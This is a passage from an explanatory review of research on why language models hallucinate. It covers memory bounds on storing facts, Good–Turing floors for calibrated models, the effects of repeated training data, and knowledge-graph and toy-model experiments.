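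- The model has a limited number of bits with which to record which statements are facts.

The closed-world assumption makes the task easier because the model can safely reject anything unfamiliar. Only limited memory stops it from doing this perfectly. Guo and Li therefore use the assumption to separate their argument from earlier ones about facts that a model never saw.

Their theorem states that the memory needed per fact is at least the KL divergence between the scores the model gives to facts and the scores it gives to non-facts:

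bits per fact ≥ Σ P(s | fact) × log₂ [P(s | fact) / P(s | non-fact)]

The sum runs over the possible scores s. If facts and non-facts receive the same scores equally often, the divergence is zero and the model needs no memory. The better the scores separate facts from non-facts, the more memory the model needs. The limit is exact when there are many facts and they are rare among plausible statements. The earlier equation for coarse storage has the same form. Its left-hand side is the KL divergence between being right with probability 1 − D and being right by chance, with probability 1/K.

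The simplest case is a filter that accepts or rejects each statement. If it accepts every fact and a fraction e of non-facts, it needs log₂(1/e) bits per fact. A false-positive rate of 1% requires 6.6 bits per fact and a rate of 0.01% requires 13.3. Each tenfold reduction adds 3.3 bits.

This memory requirement also follows from counting. Each state of the filter's memory accepts a fraction e of all statements, so the chance that a given state accepts all n random facts is e^n. The filter therefore needs about 1/e^n states for a good chance that one accepts all the facts, which takes n log₂(1/e) bits.

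Even a 1% false-positive rate would be too high for birthdays. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who isn't in the training data, and the filter checks all 365 dates. If it has a 1% chance of accepting each date, there is a 97% chance that it accepts at least one. At 0.01% per date, that chance falls to about 4%.

If the filter may reject 10% of facts, it needs 5.5 bits per fact instead of 6.6 to achieve a false-positive rate of 1%. But as the false-positive rate approaches zero, the number of bits needed per fact still grows without limit, unless the filter rejects everything. In this idealised setting, a model with a fixed number of bits per fact cannot eliminate false positives and still recognise any of its facts.

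### Why the errors can be confident

One might expect a model with too little memory to give middling scores to anything it cannot place. Guo and Li prove that this wastes memory when the model's scores are judged by logarithmic loss, which is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact. The best scores have a different pattern. Every fact gets the same score, a fraction q of non-facts get exactly that score too, and all other non-facts get zero. With b bits of memory per fact,

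q = 2^−b

To see why middling scores are wasteful, suppose the model gives a score of 0.4 to some non-facts but to no facts. That score already identifies a statement as false, so lowering it to zero reduces the loss without using more memory. Any non-facts that remain above zero must therefore share their scores with facts. Guo and Li prove that the best arrangement gives all of these facts and non-facts the same score.

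That score can be very high. Suppose that facts and non-facts count equally in training and the model has 6.6 bits per fact, so q is 1%. The group that shares the score then contains 100 facts for every non-fact, and the best score for the group is about 0.99. The average loss is about 0.01 for facts and 0.05 for non-facts. If the model scored every statement 0.5, both losses would be 0.69.

A confidence threshold can't remove these errors, because any threshold low enough to accept the facts also accepts the false statements that share their score. More memory does help. Doubling it from 6.6 to 13.3 bits per fact cuts q from 1% to 0.01%.

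However, the model's confidence in its errors depends on how much weight training gives to facts relative to non-facts. If training instead gave every date equal weight, with 364 false dates for each true one, then at a q of 1%, about 3.6 false dates would share the score of each true date. The best score for the group would be about 0.22, so the model's errors would look uncertain. The theorem shows that a model with limited memory must give some falsehoods the same score as facts, but that score is high only if the loss gives enough weight to recognising facts compared with rejecting falsehoods.

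### Experiments with random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li first trained small transformers with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Every training batch contained all the facts and an equal number of new false strings, and they varied the weight the loss gave to errors on facts. Most false strings scored near zero, but a visible group scored as highly as the facts. This was clearest when the facts' own scores were close together. When the weight was low, both sets of scores spread out, contrary to the predicted pattern.

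Putting more weight on facts made the models miss fewer of them but accept many more falsehoods. It also made them store less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore suggest training models with more emphasis on rejecting falsehoods.

The KL divergence between the measured scores was about 12% higher than the smallest divergence that could give the same losses, so the models were using their memory nearly as efficiently as possible. In one run where facts made up 0.3% of all strings, the measured value was 1.81 bits per fact and the minimum was 1.61. At 1.61 bits, about a third of all false strings would share the facts' score. The gap was wider, at 40% to 45%, when facts made up 30% of the strings, but the theorem assumes that facts are rare.

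For a more realistic test, the researchers trained adapters on Qwen3.5-2B, a pre-trained model with 2 billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 facts. These were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and real ISBNs, which identify books, in others. To make false ISBNs, they kept the first four digits of real ones, randomised the next eight and recalculated the final check digit, so that a model could not reject them just because they looked wrong.

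Across 12 runs, the measured divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, with similar results for ISBNs and random numbers. Pre-training made the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and errors. The theorem predicts this, since knowing how ISBNs work doesn't help the model tell a real one from a well-made fake.

The adapters stored only about 0.17 bits per parameter at rank 4 and 0.27 at rank 2. Halving the parameters therefore reduced the total information stored by only about a fifth, which is further evidence that rank is a poor measure of memory.

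These experiments support the predicted shape of the errors, but their scope is narrow. No model can have a divergence below the minimum, so the comparison tests how close models come to it and cannot show that the minimum is wrong. The researchers also trained the models directly to score statements as true or false. Ordinary pre-training includes no labelled falsehoods, and a language model has to write answers, so its errors may be distributed differently.

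### Dropping the closed world and optimal training

Many statements missing from the training data are true, contrary to the closed-world assumption. Dropping that assumption adds errors on facts the model never saw, without giving it more memory for those it did see. For everyday use, the assumption that the tested falsehoods are a random sample matters more. People tend to ask about well-known subjects and seldom ask a chatbot to judge a random name and date, so the share of false answers they see could be very different from q.

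Both limits apply to any learner with the stated amount of memory, however it is trained, and poor training can raise the error rate above the minimum. The claim that a model gives facts and some falsehoods the same confident score is less secure, because it describes only a model that uses its memory as well as possible.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Real facts are often related, which reduces the memory they need. Wang and colleagues extend their bound to a case where each stored fact answers c different questions. When c is 10, storing 250 facts covers half of the 5,000 questions in the earlier example, and the lowest total error falls from 0.882 to 0.716.

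In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) trained small models on facts about invented people and varied how often family members shared a birthplace, address and occupation. The more often relatives shared these details, the fewer parameters a model needed to recall at least 95% of the facts.

Related facts may still take more memory than the number of independent facts suggests. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models had an error rate of 9% on 8,192 questions based on about 820 facts, compared with 45% when every question had its own independent answer. But the error rate was 56% on 28,672 questions based on 2,868 facts. If only the number of independent facts mattered, these questions should have been easier than the 8,192 with independent answers. The models apparently also had trouble deriving the answers.

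In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained small transformers on questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", which require two facts in sequence. A transformer processes text through its layers in order, so if it finds Bob's mother in the later layers, it cannot return to the earlier ones to look up her boss. It may therefore need a second copy of the same facts in layers further on. The amount of information the models stored was most consistent with this explanation. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, one copy seemed to be enough. The evidence is indirect, and the researchers looked for the intermediate answer inside the models but did not find it.

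Larger models struggle with such questions too. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models a statement that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for the first person's birth year without letting them write out any steps. Models began to learn to do this in pre-training only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

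### Facts that compete with everything else

In a real model, the memory available for facts depends on what else the model learns, though both arguments treat it as fixed. Guo and Li argue that common patterns, such as grammar, usually come first because learning them lowers the training loss more, which leaves only the remaining memory for arbitrary facts.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. A 70-million-parameter model was trained on a mixture of 80% web text and 20% biographies of 320,000 invented people. It recalled almost none of the facts, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. If the biographies held about as much information as those in Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments, storing all the attributes would have taken only about a tenth of the model's capacity, at 2 bits per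 parameter.

Gu and colleagues explain this with the knapsack problem, in which someone has to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. A model that minimises its total loss should use each bit of memory where it reduces the loss most. If every bit reduces the loss more when used for web text, the model should store none of the biographies. It can therefore give false answers about facts that would easily have fitted in its memory.

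Adding facts can also make recall worse. Gu and colleagues trained models of 410 million parameters on web text mixed with biographies of up to 1.28 million people. Accuracy on the biographies was 24% when a quarter of them were included and 40% when 56% were, but near zero at 62.5% and with the full set. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' point about selective learners, which assumes a fixed amount of memory for facts. In this experiment, the biographies' share of the text was fixed instead, so adding people made each biography appear less often. Storing a biography then reduced the total loss by less, which made the model less likely to give it any memory.

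### Keeping facts outside the model

A model that can look up facts does not have to store them. Houliston and colleagues compared small models that had to memorise facts with models that learned to query a database. The memorising models needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact, or roughly one parameter per bit. The models with a database also needed more parameters as the number of facts grew, but only up to around 1,000 facts.

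Below that point, the database models mostly memorised particular facts and did badly with new databases. Above it, they learned a general rule for writing queries that also worked for facts they had never seen. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can do this for any number of people, with a parameter count that depends only on how many kinds of fact it has to look up.

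Developers can also build lookups into pre-training. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) kept some facts in a database and left the retrieved values out of the training loss, so training did not push the model to memorise them. On standard tests, their models were competitive with significantly larger ones.

A model that looks facts up is not limited by how many it can store, but it must find and use the right one. When Wang and colleagues put many facts into the prompt and asked, in different words, about one near the middle, errors rose with the number of facts. They treat this only as an analogy to their bound, since the model could read the facts in the prompt and did not need to have stored them.

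## Facts too rare and patterns too complex for the model

A model with unlimited memory could still give false answers about facts that its training text never stated. Guo and Li exclude this problem by making a closed-world assumption. In 1953, I. J. Good built on an idea of Alan Turing's and published a way to estimate how much is missing from a sample such as the training text.

### Estimating what the text leaves out

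Suppose a small body of text states people's birthdays 20 times:

| Person | Times the text states the birthday |
|---|---|
| A president | 8 |
| A singer | 5 |
| A footballer | 3 |
| Ada Moreno | 1 |
| A village doctor | 1 |
| A printer | 1 |
| A chemist | 1 |

Four of the 20 statements concern a person whose birthday appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next birthday statement is about someone new is therefore 4/20, or 20%. This chance is called the missing mass.

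This is because if you set aside one of the 20 statements at random, there is a 4 in 20 chance that the other 19 contain nothing about that person. The 21st statement is compared with 20 others instead of 19, so the chance that it is about someone new is almost the same.

The estimate uses the share of statements, not of people. Four of the seven people here (57%) are singletons, but they account for only 20% of the statements. The estimate is very rough with so few statements. David McAllester and Luis Ortiz published a guarantee in 2003 that implies an estimate from a million independent statements has a 99% probability of being within 0.6 percentage points of the truth.

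### A floor for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower limit on false statements. Their main example is posts about who ate what, when, where and why, such as one reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Nobody can work out from other text whether such a post is true. The model in their argument writes statements freely, without a question to answer. The premises are:

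- The training documents are independent samples from a fixed distribution of text.
- Each document contains at most one such statement, and all the statements are true.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- Given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and one can expect them to be equally common.

With 99% probability, a model trained on n documents then satisfies

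hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration here means a mismatch between the model and real text. When statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, a calibrated model writes statements from each group as often as they appear in real text.

Suppose 20% of new posts would make statements that are absent from the training text. A calibrated model must then assign at least roughly 20% of its probability to unseen statements. Almost all unseen statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. If half of the posts about lunches occur exactly once, about half of the model's statements about lunches will be false.

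This lower bound could not be much higher for calibrated models in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple, almost perfectly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton share. It mostly repeats facts from its training text and otherwise picks unseen statements at random.

The bound is far less informative about birthdays. There are 364 false dates for every true one, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which more than cancels a singleton share of 20%.

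### From writing statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues removed this weakness in 2025 with a more general argument that also allows for questions and abstentions. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The revision changed some examples but kept the central result.

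The argument compares writing valid statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training distribution, where everything is valid, and half are random picks from E plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it would write it with probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. If m is the share of the test that the model gets wrong, then

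error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements that it accepts and how often the training distribution produces them.

The proof counts the two kinds of mistake separately:

1. *Falsehoods that the model accepts.* Each one makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/E. These falsehoods therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to m.
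2. *Valid statements that the model rejects.* Suppose they make up a share r of the training distribution. They are r/2 of the test, so they add r to 2m. The model must write statements that it rejects with a total probability of at least r − δ. It gives each valid one at most 1/E, so all the valid ones together account for at most V/E. The rest, at least r − δ − V/E, is false.

Adding the two parts gives the bound. For questions, V/E becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of false answers to any question.

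If the village schoolteacher's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero. With one valid answer, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

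### Facts with no pattern

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the argument leads back to singletons. With 99% probability, a model trained on N examples satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of false answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/E is about half a percentage point.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) proves this by treating the schoolteacher's birthday as if it were chosen at random after training. This is valid because an answer that never appeared in the training data cannot have affected training. Whatever dates the model accepts or rejects, it then gets half of the test about her wrong on average. Its error rate on the whole test is therefore at least about half the missing mass, and doubling that bound gives the missing mass. Because the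 missing mass is unknown, the proof estimates it with the singleton share, using Good–Turing.

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact minimum depends on the amount of data. For a perfectly calibrated model and the same 20% share, the formula gives 7.7% with a million training examples and 18.0% with 100 million.

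The errors in the proof all concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text. The proof uses singletons only to estimate how much is missing, so a model could memorise every singleton, including Moreno's birthday, and the floor would be the same. The floor also assumes that questions about each person are as common among users as in the training text. If users ask mostly about presidents and singers, the error rate can be much lower.

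Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the floor either. The theorem already allows for such answers and excludes them from the singleton count. A calibrated model can say "I don't know" as often as the answer appears in its training text and still guess the rest of the time.

This helps to explain why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, which the training text repeats many times, but often invent a date when the correct one appears only in a single obituary. The formula does not include the number of parameters, which supports the hypothesis that a larger model will make just as many errors from missing evidence, as long as it remains calibrated and the training text stays the same.

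### Patterns that a model cannot express

A model can also fail to recognise valid statements because of its design. The smallest share of the test that a given type of model can get wrong, across all parameter settings and thresholds, is written m*. Replacing m with m* in the general bound gives a floor that training cannot remove. This is underfitting in the strict sense, because the model cannot represent a pattern that is present in the text.

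Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the two before it. The opening "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "his mind", but the model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next one. If it writes "her" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first opening and q after the second. The average error rate is exactly one half for any q, and this lower bound holds whether or not the model is calibrated.

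A larger table of word counts would not help a trigram model. The model would have to look back eight words to reach "She" or "He", and the text needed to learn such a table grows exponentially with the number of words it covers. Transformers solved this problem by using much longer stretches of text.

Letter counting is a less clear-cut example. In May 2025, when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Models receive text as tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model as V3, reached the correct answer of 1 by spelling the word out letter by letter, which took extra steps but no extra parameters.

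More parameters can reduce this kind of error if they let a model express distinctions that it previously could not. For example, a larger model might store the spelling of more tokens. But adding parameters does not widen the window of a model that sees only two words at a time.

References to books and articles usually appear many times, on authors' websites, in CVs and in other papers, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. If they are right, larger models should invent fewer references.

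### Varying the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and hallucination by controlling how often each fact appeared. They drew the number of repeats from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. They varied the singleton share by changing the shape of the distribution.

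Their simplest models were bigrams, which predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and had it write 10,000 new ones. A record that matched no real one counted as a hallucination. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

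A hallucination rate of half the singleton share can be consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton share. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not check it exactly. Some of the errors must also come from the bigram's short window. It picks a year based only on the genre, because the film is outside its window, and models with longer windows hallucinated less.

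They then deliberately miscalibrated some models by counting some training records twice. In some cases, counting 312 of 5,000 records twice halved the hallucination rate while increasing miscalibration. When they doubled every record, both measures returned to their starting values because the relative frequencies were unchanged.

For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two T5 and two GPT-2 models, all small by current standards, on biographies of invented people. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less.

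In one experiment with T5-small, the singleton share was about 28%. Two-thirds of the way through training, the researchers began repeating 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. The error rate on direct questions, such as a request for a named person's birthday, ended about where it had been before the change. It would have kept falling slowly without the repetition.

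Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models, whose decoder-only design is closer to that of most current language models. Early repetition reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8–10% and made no lasting difference in the T5 models. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models.

The 40% reduction is also weak evidence about how often a model hallucinates when it answers questions. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote without being asked about anyone in particular. A model can improve on this measure by writing more often about the people whose biographies it saw repeatedly, while still having no information about the schoolteacher. The researchers warn of this bias toward repeated biographies.

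### When the corpus outgrows the bound

Kalai and Vempala's floor depends on a strong premise, that one can expect all unseen statements to be equally common. They also proved a version without it, which requires only that unseen statements be equally likely to be true. In that version, the correction term grows with the size of the training corpus. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, write it as

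hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − K(n + 1)/(εU)

where K is the largest possible number of facts, U is the number of unseen statements, and the bound holds with probability 1 − ε. Suppose there are at most a million facts and a trillion unseen statements. At 99% probability, the last term passes 1 after about 10,000 documents, and the bound then says nothing. This might suggest that enough data could eliminate hallucination.

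Das and Srivastava show that it can't do so by itself. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it writes a statement absent from its training data. A model trained only on true statements can't hallucinate without innovating. In the other direction, they prove that with probability at least 1 − ε,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(εU))

This is because any given unseen statement has at most a K/U chance of being true, and the model has no information about which ones are. With the same million facts and trillion statements, there is a 99% probability that at least 99.99% of the model's innovation is false. This result does not depend on calibration or on the premise about equally common statements, and it does not weaken as the corpus grows.

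However, it no longer gives a useful prediction from the training data alone. Das and Srivastava also derive a lower bound from the missing mass under these weaker premises, but this bound is smaller by a factor of K + 1. With a million possible facts, a missing mass of 20% implies a hallucination rate of at least about 0.00002%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Getting a meaningful figure requires measuring how often the model makes new statements.

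Their experiments give the theory limited support. They trained models with windows of two to seven words on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked people and four language models whether each new text could be a review. The failure rate closely tracked the innovation rate. But this tests whether a text is coherent enough to pass as a review, not whether it is true.

The theorem also applies only to facts that nobody could infer. The statement that 17 is less than 252,395 may be new, but a model can work it out from a rule. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

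### Why hallucination is still avoidable

None of these results shows that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala say so explicitly, despite their paper's title. Their lower bound on hallucination applies to models that reproduce the statistics of their training text, and developers can train a model to do something else.

A model that avoids errors about missing facts has to be miscalibrated in their sense, but its confidence need not be misleading. Suppose the training text almost always follows "The schoolteacher's birthday is" with a date. A model that answers "I don't know" predicts that text badly, although it describes its own knowledge correctly. Miscalibration alone does not prevent errors. If the model put all its probability on one wrong date, δ would be 1 and the lower bound on its error rate would vanish, but it would be wrong every time.

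Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In a companion post, they reject the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucination. Whether developers train models to abstain is a separate matter, and many tests discourage abstaining by rewarding guesses.

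## Repeated data, memorisation and overfitting in pre-training

Repeating a fact in the training text makes a model more likely to store it, but too much repetition can make the model worse at predicting new text. The amount of repetition that is best for recalling facts such as birthdays may therefore reduce the model's overall performance.

The harm comes from overfitting, not from the kind of memorisation needed to recall Ada Moreno's birthday. For example, a model asked to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" might write "fonder" instead. It has memorised the proverb correctly, but relies on it so much that it gets a different task wrong.

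### Larger models memorise more

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters the openings of passages from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. Larger models might have just been better at guessing, so the researchers gave the same openings to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

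Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, tested whether overfitting explained the extra memorisation. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on 103 million tokens, and counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction. They defined the start of overfitting as the first epoch in which predictions of held-out text got worse. Larger models had memorised more of the training text before that point. The measure overstates memorisation because it also counts tokens that any good model would predict. Even so, larger models fitted their training text more closely without yet getting worse on new text.

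### When repeated text does harm

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on data that was 90% unique text and 10% copies of a small subset. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform about as well as a model half its size. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny subset very many times, did little damage. The researchers suspect that the damage peaks when the subset is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses up much of the model's capacity.

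Repetition damaged copying more than general prediction. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, the most harmful number of repetitions hurt performance on a copying test as much as cutting the model to a third of its size. On ordinary held-out text, the harm was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most 15%. A model that copies badly can get a name wrong even when the prompt contains it.

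In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with training lengths scaled to model size. Damage again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, which fell from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 for one with 344 million. At its worst, repetition wasted the equivalent of 19% of the smaller model's training compute and 33% of the larger one's. These percentages are rough because they depend on a curve fitted to only six runs without repetition.

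These experiments repeated only part of the data. When developers repeat a whole corpus, the effect of model size depends on whether the corpus grows too. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated training with training on the same amount of fresh text. For models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, the extra loss closely followed

extra loss ≈ 0.02 × [(R − 1) × N/U]^1.07

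where R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The loss is in bits per byte of text. Four epochs on a billion tokens would cost a model with 100 million parameters about 0.006 bits per byte, and one with 300 million about 0.018.

With a billion unique tokens, held-out loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a 127-million-parameter model, but after about four for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the researchers increased the amount of unique web text in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs stayed close to four at every size. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also found that larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times.

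A larger model can perform better than a smaller one even if it overfits sooner. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that, with the same compute and 500 million unique tokens, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs predicted held-out text better than one with 700 million trained for ten. However, *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that, with 200 million unique tokens, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when the number of epochs was tuned for each.

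The limits also depend on the training method. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which penalises large parameter values. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay at ten times the standard strength reduced the harm from repetition by about 70%.

### An experiment where every fact is known

Held-out loss does not show whether a model recalls particular facts. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) measured recall directly in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* by training models only on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph. This database stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a fact might link an album to the name of one of its tracks. Each fact appeared once per epoch, always in the same format.

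The models had 3.15 million, 25.2 million, 113 million, about 400 million or 1.61 billion parameters, not counting their token tables. Hron and colleagues varied the amount of data and the number of epochs:

| Share of the data | Facts | Epochs tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5 million | 1, 2, 10, 20, 100 and 200 |
| 10% | 65 million | 1, 2, 10 and 20 |
| 100% | 558 million | 1 and 2 |

They then gave each model a subject and a relation and had it supply the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects recorded for that pair. This definition is narrow, but it removes the usual uncertainty about whether a model ever saw the right answer. The researchers also held out every fact about some subjects, so that a model could not work out a person's age from a date of birth in its training data.

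On a fixed dataset, larger and longer-trained models generally hallucinated less about facts in their training data. Models needed at least 20 epochs to get close to the lowest hallucination rate for their size. The largest, longest-trained models on the 1% dataset still got about 5% of these facts wrong. Every model got at least half of the held-out facts wrong. Some held-out answers were evidently guessable from general patterns, but many, such as track names, were not.

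More data made recall worse when model size and the number of epochs stayed the same. In ordinary text, additional documents often repeat facts or illustrate common patterns, but here the extra data mostly added new facts to store. This supports the hypothesis that larger models reduce underfitting, as long as the number of facts does not also grow.

The models with hallucination rates of 5% or less on their training data were about ten times larger than the compute-optimal size for the number of tokens they trained on. That optimum, from Hoffmann and colleagues, minimises average loss on ordinary text, most of which a model can predict without memorising it, so there is no reason to expect it to minimise false answers about arbitrary facts. The factor of ten may not apply to ordinary training data, where common facts appear many times in different words.

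A lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the largest model's remaining 5% of errors. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that models can store about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, which would give this model roughly 250 bits for each of the 6.5 million facts. Each fact was only about 13 tokens long, including markers that were the same every time.

Some of the errors came from random sampling. The 5% figure is for a temperature of 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. At a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most likely token, the rate fell to about 1.5%. But the model also gave fewer of the right answers to questions that had several, such as a request for the names of all of a paper's authors.

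### Enough repetition to recall, too much to generalise

Training for more than 20 epochs helped the models recall facts they had seen, but eventually increased their errors on held-out facts, especially at a temperature of 0. The models never had any information about the held-out subjects to lose, so the increase came from losing some of their ability to guess from general patterns.

Chai and Xiong's model, with 2 billion parameters and a billion unique training tokens, reached its lowest held-out loss after about four epochs, far fewer than the 20 or more that Hron and colleagues needed for good recall. The two experiments used very different data, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But together they suggest that repeating an entire corpus until a model can recall the rarest facts in it would often worsen its predictions on held-out text.

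Developers can repeat only part of the corpus, as in the selective repetition that Miao and Kearns tested, but this can also raise the loss. Chai and Xiong took half of the training tokens from a repeated subset and kept the total at 20 tokens per parameter. Showing the subset twice raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte. Showing it eight times raised it by between 0.022 and 0.034, with smaller increases for larger models. Their formula predicts only a modest advantage for larger models because unique data grew in proportion to model size. In the formula, this advantage comes from token tables making up a smaller share of larger models' parameters.

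How the repeats are spaced also matters. Showing each block of text several times in a row, rather than once per epoch, raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also almost eliminated the gap between training and held-out loss. A model with a small gap, often taken as a sign of little overfitting, can therefore predict new text much worse than a model with a larger one.

Varying the wording of repeated facts may avoid the conflict. The repetition experiments used exact copies, which reward memorising the wording as well as the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed several versions of each biography before they could use the facts to answer questions. Chai and Xiong provide weaker evidence, because they kept the words the same and changed only how the text was split into tokens on each repetition. This reduced the rise in loss between 4 and 16 epochs from 0.218 to 0.054 bits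 per byte, but made the loss slightly higher with four or fewer epochs.

### Whether larger models' errors are harder to detect

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag hallucinations. For the most flexible detector, they retrained all the parameters of a copy of the language model to distinguish the original model's true answers from its false ones. They checked the answers against the knowledge graph and tested each detector on answers it had not trained on.

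The detectors' accuracy generally rose with the size of the language model, but accuracy is misleading when few answers are false. If only 5% of a model's answers are false, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. The researchers therefore preferred to measure the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) against recall (the share of false answers that are flagged) at different thresholds. This area was smaller for larger, longer-trained models, so they concluded that these models' hallucinations were harder to detect.

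This measure depends on how common hallucinations are, although they also stated that it does not. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If half of a model's answers are false, 94% of the flagged answers are false. If only 5% of the model's answers are false, the detector's precision falls to 46%. A detector that flagged answers at random would have an area of about 0.5 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

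The area could therefore shrink even if false answers remained just as easy to tell from true ones. The result still matters in practice, because a user who checks every flagged answer from a better model will find more false alarms. But it is weaker evidence that a larger model's errors look more like its correct answers. Guo and Li's theory gives some reason to expect errors that look like facts, since a model that uses limited memory efficiently gives some falsehoods the same score as facts, but it also predicts fewer such falsehoods as memory grows. Comparing detectors on samples with equal numbers of true and false answers would separate the two explanations.

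### Tiny models trained on sums and capitals

Hron and colleagues found a conflict between recall and generalisation as training got longer. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, looked for one as models got larger. They trained four transformers to add and subtract single-digit numbers, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They separately trained models of nearly the same sizes on 50 statements of the form "Capital of X is Y". The results were:

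| Parameters (arithmetic model) | Correct on the four missing calculations, ten attempts each | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

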